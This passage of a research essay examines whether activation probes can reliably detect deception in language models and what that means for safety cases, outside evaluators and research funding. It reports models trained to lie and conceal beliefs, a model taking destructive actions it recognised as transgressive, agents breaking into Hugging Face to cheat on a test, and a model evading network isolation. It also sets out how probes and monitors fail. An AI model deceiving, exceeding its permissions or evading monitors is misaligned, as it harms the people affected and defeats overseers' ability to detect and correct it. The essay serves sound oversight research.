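Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the probe's alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens, even though the probe scores an answer by averaging its token scores. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive answers.

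Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tested several detectors on two kinds of lie. For the first, they prompted an ordinary model to lie about trivia it could answer correctly. For the second, they fine-tuned models to conceal something. One of these models treated the user as a woman, choosing feminine word forms when it translated her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender if she asked. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.50.

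| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe, applied to the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe applied to the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| A classifier that uses the model's replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the fall for Goldowsky-Dill's probe came from its threshold. Its AUROC, the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still scored many lies above honest answers, but the old threshold no longer separated the two. It also did no better than chance when a prompt, rather than fine-tuning, made a model conceal the user's gender, so the kind of lie was enough to make it fail.

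A separate language model that read the suspect model's written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This is partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that other comparisons between probes and monitors that read text have given mixed results.

A probe with a high AUROC can also be a poor alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, so if errors on different turns were independent, an honest run of 20 turns would set off at least one alarm about a third of the time at the 2% threshold. Among 10,000 runs of that length, 100 of them deceptive,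 the probe would catch about 57 deceptive runs and wrongly flag about 3,300 honest ones.

The deceptive runs in this result came from Google's Gemini, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which had processed the same transcripts. The probe therefore measured how GLM-4.7-Flash represented the text, not what Gemini represented as true. That may be useful for catching misconduct, but it is closer to a human simulator than to a direct translator.

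### Whether the model has a concept of deception

To train or test a probe, researchers need examples they know are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that there aren't yet enough good ones. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something, and they describe three ways an example can look like strategic deception when it isn't.

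The behaviour may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a response to the name, with no aim of misleading her. The model may also be playing a role. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test scenario in which it was a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asked it about a possible breach. It answered with stage directions, including "I snap to attention", which suggests that it treated the exercise as fiction. Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes, and a model isn't lying if it believes its answer. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it usually kept saying it was Qwen when questioned.

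The same problem affects models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of these models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to deny. When a probe fails to detect lying in such a model, the probe may be faulty or the model may not have been lying.

Even with perfect labels, deception might not correspond to anything specific in the model's ontology, although people have a single word for it. Smith and colleagues compare it to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens an attack by another. An opponent can recognise the pattern, but the program may have no feature for it, because each move comes from a separate search. They expect the simpler kinds of deception to come from separate mechanisms. If so, there is no reason to expect a probe trained on one kind to detect the others.

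### Internal readings in system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing the tests it ran. Some of these tests now use the model's internal representations. For the Claude Opus 4.5 card, published in November 2025, Anthropic monitored features while investigating cases where the model deceived by omission. One section of the card covers the model's internal conflation of roleplay with deception, the same confusion that makes labels unreliable.

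Anthropic suppressed internal representations of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, in Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. Anthropic then ran behavioural audits and tests of deception and sycophancy on the altered model. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition should make it behave worse.

Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised it was being evaluated without saying so, and studied whether suppressing this awareness changed the model's behaviour (Yalvaçer, *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*). It also used a sparse autoencoder, whose features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and estimated which features affected the model's output (notes in *White-Box Interpretability*).

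In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. An active feature is not enough to support such a claim, because a feature for transgression might track the model's own judgement of its actions or respond to any text in which a reader would notice a transgression. Suppressing the feature is a better test than reading it, because it shows whether the feature affects behaviour, but suppression can also disturb other information represented along the same direction.

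### Interchange interventions

The theory of causal abstraction offers a more precise way to test what a representation does. It defines when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains its method using a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The question is whether the network first computes *x* + *y*, stores the result at some location *L*, and then adds *z*.

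Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and researchers want to test the hypothesis that it stores *x* + *y* at location *L*. They give the network 1, 2 and 3, and it outputs 6. They then run it on 4, 5 and 6 and record the activations at *L*. Next, they run it on 1, 2 and 3 again but replace the activations at *L* with the recorded ones, which is called an interchange intervention. If *L* stores *x* + *y*, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If *L* stored only *x*, it would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The hypothesis is correct if the network's output matches its prediction for every pair of inputs.

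A probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe reads. Geiger and colleagues applied their method to two networks that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The network with 88% accuracy partly followed the logical structure they had proposed, but they found no such structure in the one with 46% accuracy.

The same method could test a deception probe. Suppose a shopping assistant has information that a phone's battery is faulty. In one transcript it warns the customer, and in another it hides the fault. A researcher takes the part of the activations that the probe uses in the second transcript and copies it into the first. If this part represents an intention to deceive, the assistant should start hiding the fault from the customer but still use the information elsewhere, for example when it orders spare parts. If the assistant only becomes vaguer, or stops using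 the information altogether, the probe is detecting something else.

### A validity check based on natural latents

Interchange interventions test whether a model uses a representation. The conditions for a natural latent add a test of whether the representation is the kind of concept that other models should share. Together they suggest a check for any probe:

1. Split each transcript into two halves and apply the probe to each half separately.
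2. Measure how much the two readings disagree.
3. Look for dependence between the halves that the reading leaves unexplained.
4. Swap the representation between transcripts and test whether behaviour changes as predicted.
5. Repeat the process in a second model and compare the readings.

This is a proposal, not established practice, and nobody appears to have carried it out on a deception probe.

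Wentworth and Lorell usually picture their observables as separated in time or space, like the two halves of a transcript. The researcher has to run the model on each half separately, because a language model's activations late in a text also contain information about what came earlier. She should also remove any instruction to lie, because the probe might detect that instead of deception. Each half must be long enough to give the model a chance to deceive, since a single lie near the end can't be detected from the first half.

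Suppose the probe reports deception in 50% of transcripts, and its readings from the two halves of each transcript agree 97% of the time. If we take the reading from the first half as the latent, it has an entropy of 1 bit. Given the second reading, the remaining uncertainty about the first is at most *H*(0.03), or 0.19 bits, where *H* is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. The redundancy error is therefore at most 19% of the latent's entropy. It may be lower, because the second half may contain information that the probe misses.

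If the probe reports deception in only 1% of transcripts, the concept carries 0.08 bits, so an error of 0.19 bits would be more than twice the total information. Agreement of 97% is also impossible if both readings are positive for 1% of transcripts. Even if they were never positive for the same transcript, they would agree on the 98% of transcripts where both were negative.

| Positive readings in each half | Agreement | Total information (bits) | Uncertainty left (bits) | Share left |
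|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.081 | 0.081 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.081 | 0.055 | 68% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 0.081 | 0.009 | 11% |

Researchers should therefore compare the error with the total information at the base rate they expect in use. A balanced test set can be misleading. Suppose the second reading differs from the first 3% of the time, whether the first is positive or negative. If the first is positive for 1% of transcripts, only about a quarter of the transcripts with a positive second reading also have a positive first reading.

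If deception is a single natural latent, then once we know whether a transcript is deceptive, its first half should give us no more information about its second half. Suppose half of the deceptive transcripts contain flattery, the other half contain sabotage, and none contain both. The first half of a deceptive transcript then shows which kind to expect in the second, so one bit of dependence remains between the two halves. Separate probes for flattery and sabotage would be better than a single probe for deception.

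In practice, as with the two halves of an article about trees, most of the leftover dependence comes from a shared subject and style, so the mediation error for whole texts will always be large. It is also hard to measure. There are far more possible texts than any researcher can collect, so she has to sort them into types. For two unrelated variables with *k* values each and *n* samples, the usual estimate of mutual information is too high by about

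(*k* − 1)² / (2*n* ln 2) bits

With 50 types and 10,000 honest transcripts, the two halves would appear to share about 0.17 bits even if they were independent, which is about twice the total information in a concept with a base rate of 1%. Shuffling the halves, as in the correction for similarity scores, shows how much of the estimate is due to chance. Using fewer types reduces the error but hides any dependence within a type.

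She could instead train a model to predict the second half from the first half and the deception reading together. If this predicts better than the reading alone, the two halves still share some dependence that the reading doesn't account for. If it doesn't, the predictor may not be good enough to detect the dependence.

It would be more practical for the researcher to choose narrower observables, recording for each half only whether the model said something false about something it answers correctly in other contexts. With two possible values in each half, the error in the estimate is negligible, and she can check whether the deception reading explains the correlation between false statements in the two halves. The translation theorem would then apply only to what these records contain, not to everything people mean by deception.

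Before swapping parts of the activations, the researcher would write down how she expects the model's behaviour to change, then count how often it changes that way. She would also swap random parts of the same size for comparison, since any large change may disrupt an answer.

The second model needs its own probe. Both models should process the same transcripts, and the researcher can compare the two probes' readings in bits, as she did for the two halves. The second model should ideally come from another developer. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Two probes could agree for the same reason if both models came from one developer.

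### How the check can fail

The most serious failure occurs when a probe detects a proxy for its target and the proxy is itself a natural latent. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that deception probes often flag fiction and roleplay. Almost any page of a novel shows that it is fiction, so a probe that detected fiction instead of deception would give nearly the same reading for both halves of a transcript. Another model would probably have the concept of fiction too. Swapping the concept would change the model's behaviour, and only testing a specific prediction about lies would reveal the mistake.

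"What a person would believe" is a proxy of the same kind. The forester's opinion of a tree may be as easy to infer from two separate sets of observations as the tree's health is, and two models could both represent it. The natural latent conditions show whether a reading tracks something definite, but not what that thing is. To identify it, researchers need cases where they know more than the person whose judgement the model might be simulating. They could dig up the roots of some trees that the forester judged healthy and compare the probe's readings with what they find. To test a probe for deception, they need examples of honest fiction, lies in a plain style, and false statements that fool most readers.

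The concept may also change as models become more capable. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. Across 31 models, Cooney and colleagues also found that detectors of prompted lies generally worked better on more capable models. A check on a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one. A more capable model might also have separate concepts for white lies, bluffing and sabotage where a smaller one had only one. Developers would need to repeat the check for each new model, and perhaps during training.

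Methods that rely on a model's account of itself can vary in the same way. When Cooney and colleagues asked about four hidden behaviours, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in response to 17.5–20% of the questions, and two newer Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. Detectors that depend on written plans could also stop working. Current models tend to write out complicated plans before acting on them, but Smith and colleagues warn that future models may not need to.

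Finally, a concept may be spread over many features. Boxo and colleagues found a direction that predicted deception, removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until new probes could no longer predict deception. They found about 20 such directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Some of these directions may represent the same concept, while others may represent different things that correlate with deception.

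Swapping only one of these directions could leave the behaviour unchanged even if the model uses the concept, because the other directions would still carry the original value. The researcher could swap all of them together, but the more directions she swaps, the more unrelated information she moves. If a smaller group of directions produced the predicted change and random groups of the same size did not, she would have good evidence that the concept lies in that group, though no single direction in it would reliably indicate deception.

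## What developers, funders and regulators could decide differently

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when nobody knows whether a deception probe works on it. No law or company policy appears to be based on the natural abstraction hypothesis, but several policies from autumn 2026 raise questions the research could help answer, such as how much can be concluded from a reading of a model's internals and whether outside evaluators need access to those internals. The links below between findings and decisions are inferences, not stated policy.

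### The cost of each kind of error

A developer who relies on a concept that the model doesn't have might release a dangerous system because a probe found no deception. If she neglects a concept that the model does have, she might miss a warning that never appeared in the model's text, or pay to build something that ordinary training had already produced.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the concept and the reading tracks it. Let *G* be the gain from relying on the reading if so, and *L* the loss if not. Relying on it is worthwhile on average only if *p* · *G* > (1 − *p*) · *L*, which means

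*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

Suppose a developer wants to skip a slow manual review because a probe found nothing. If a mistake would cost 99 times as much as the review, she has to be about 99% sure that the probe is right. A funder considering a $1 million experiment can accept much longer odds. If the experiment would bring a net benefit of $19 million if the hypothesis is true and lose the $1 million otherwise, it is worth funding at any probability above 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who thinks the hypothesis is as likely as not could reasonably pay for research on it and still refuse to base a release on it.

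The probability also applies to a particular concept in a particular model. Evidence that networks represent trees in similar ways should make a funder more optimistic about the whole programme, but it gives a developer little reason to trust a measurement of deception in a model.

Using a reading to add an alarm is much safer than using it to remove a safeguard, because the main risk of adding an alarm is false alarms. These can still be very disruptive. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got around its network isolation, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A false alarm could cause a similar delay.

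### Release and continued training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as a way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop and deploy.

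OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September it published guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, keep transcripts that nobody can alter, and monitor runs live, with an automatic pause if something goes wrong. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

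By November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) emphasizes how reliably monitors can detect misconduct from a model's written reasoning and actions. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI uses activation probes only as a first screen and does not use them for frontier reinforcement learning.

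Present evidence supports giving probes this limited role. Suppose a developer believes that 10% of a model's answers in some setting are deceptive. With a corrected threshold, Goldowsky-Dill's probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers, with an intended false-alarm rate of about 1%. At those rates, an answer the probe doesn't flag has a 2.9% chance of being deceptive. But on models trained to lie, the probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.52. At the same false-alarm rate, it would catch 5% of lies, and an unflagged answer would still have a 9.6% chance of being deceptive. A developer who doesn't know which kind of lie to expect can't tell which figure applies.

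An alarm is more informative than a clean reading. Even if the probe catches only 5% of lies, an alarm raises the probability of a lie from 10% to about 36%, provided that the false-alarm rate really is 1%. In a safety case, developers could therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate and give a clean reading almost no weight.

That could change if a probe passed the validity check based on natural latents in several models, including one from another developer, and detected lies that researchers had confirmed independently. The developer could then support a claim about a new model with results from models whose lies are known. If researchers found instead that models represent flattery, sabotage and bluffing as unrelated concepts, developers should report a separate reading for each in a safety case and ignore any single "deception score".

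A safety case should also cover how much a probe's mistakes overlap with those of other monitors. If a monitor that reads text misses 20% of misconduct, a probe misses 30%, and their errors are independent, together they miss 6%. But if the probe misses everything that the text monitor misses, together they still miss 20%, so the probe adds nothing. The overlap might be larger if the text monitor and the model have similar concepts. For example, both might confuse deception with fiction.

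The case for internal readings is strongest for evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Anthropic already suppresses this recognition inside its models to see whether their behaviour changes. Developers could include such results in a safety case without assuming that all models represent tests in the same way, but they would still have to check that the suppression changed nothing else.

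The guidelines also recommend keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. The same precaution makes sense for activations. A developer who adds or deletes a concept's direction during fine-tuning shouldn't use readings along that direction as the main evidence that the model is safe, because the weights may have adjusted to compensate.

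### What outside evaluators may examine

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge.

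In October Anthropic gave access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this access as roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company withholds its architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share it where it really matters.

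OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The table combines the Anthropic arrangement with the OpenAI terms that the blogger thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Internal systems, with the exceptions above |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from saved versions of the model, transcripts, monitoring records |
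| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected models and saved versions, training data, monitoring systems, some staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

Only Goodfire's task explicitly involves model internals, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety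 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

Whether evaluators need a model's activations depends on what they are testing. Outputs may be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but not that it is honest, because an evaluator with the same limited evidence as the developers can't tell an honest model from one that simulates the developers' judgement.

An evaluator with recorded activations can apply a probe and test whether two halves of a transcript give the same reading. She also needs permission to replace activations to find out whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The developer can keep the weights, run the model and let her record or change activations through a controlled connection. But she has to know enough about the architecture to choose a layer, so withholding all architectural details would be a serious obstacle. She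 would also need to fine-tune a copy of the model to build test models with known hidden behaviour.

Confidentiality makes it harder to compare models from different developers. At Anthropic, for example, METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. But evaluators can compare two probes using only their readings. Two developers could run their probes on the same 10,000 transcripts and each give the evaluators one reading per transcript, which would reveal very little about either model's architecture.

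If probes transfer between models, an evaluator could develop them on openly available models and get useful results from a new one within weeks. Activation access would then be worth demanding even for short assessments. If every model needs its own probe, a team like Transluce's, which has six weeks, would probably learn more from transcripts, training data and interviews. Current evidence suggests that deception probes don't transfer well. There is better evidence for letting evaluators edit activations, because suppressing a model's awareness of being tested can reveal a problem that doesn't show in its normal outputs.

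A reliable probe would also help evaluators choose what to read. Researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators wrote, in a post quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that the agents' reports were often wrong or missed key details.

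Lawmakers face the same choice. Anthropic backed transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315). Amodei later argued that transparency was no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block unsafe models. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included audits and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

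An audit requirement that grants access to "relevant information" might cover only documents and test results. The research supports giving auditors the right to run the model, and to record and edit its activations where the audit question requires it. It does not support writing a particular probe into law, because a probe that works on today's models may fail on the next generation.

### Which research to fund

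Evaluation attracts far more money than the theory of abstraction. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and incident investigations. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The UK government's AI Security Institute employs researchers who test deception detectors, such as Cooney and colleagues.

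Large grants for natural abstractions are hard to find. The programme has an estimated one to ten full-time researchers. Assuming each costs $200,000 a year, the total would be at most $2 million, or less than 3% of METR's commitments. Funders who think it is the right approach could therefore fund more of the theory without giving up much else.

Chan and colleagues would start with empirical interpretability because it was already producing evidence on whether AI systems share human concepts. They advised theorists to work on open conceptual problems, such as finite systems and encoding, before writing more formal proofs of the existing results.

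Wentworth argued that researchers need theory to interpret their experiments. They already understand a network's inputs and can inspect every calculation it performs, he argued, but this hasn't solved the interpretability problem. Their methods had worked mainly on small, simple mechanisms, such as edge detectors in image networks, and broke down on larger ones. He thought that adding formal detail before finding the right definitions would waste effort. He also conceded that the need for a theory of abstraction isn't obvious to outsiders and may become clear only to people who have repeatedly failed to make progress on agency without one. He may be right, but funders can check very little of this argument for themselves.

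Jenner agreed that existing methods had worked mainly on small mechanisms. He thought a theory would be most useful for identifying which parts of a network are natural abstractions. Researchers could then work out what each part means from a few examples. At present they often start with what activates a particular unit, and that unit may not correspond to any single concept.

Developments since that exchange support both sides. Sparse autoencoders have given researchers thousands of candidate concepts without using Wentworth's theory. But different runs produce different sets of features, and researchers have no agreed way to decide which to trust. A theory that identified the right ones would be valuable if its criteria worked on real networks.

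Funders could pay for a direct test of natural latents, which has not yet been done. Small models trained on artificial text would be enough, so the test needs neither a frontier model nor a company's permission. It may also be a better use of money than further proofs, since language models helped Lorell repair a failed proof in about a month.

Some theoretical work would be worth funding alongside the test. A commenter on the review recommended learning theory, the study of how much data and computation a learner needs to acquire a concept. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't cover those requirements. Developers would learn more about future systems from results about which latents training can produce than from another theorem about ideal agents.

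If the features that recur across runs have small mediation and redundancy errors and translate between models about as well as the theorem predicts, funders should support more work on the theory, starting with how networks encode abstractions. If the models predict well but no compact set of features comes close to meeting the mediation and redundancy conditions, the theorem will still be true, but the money would do more good in empirical interpretability.
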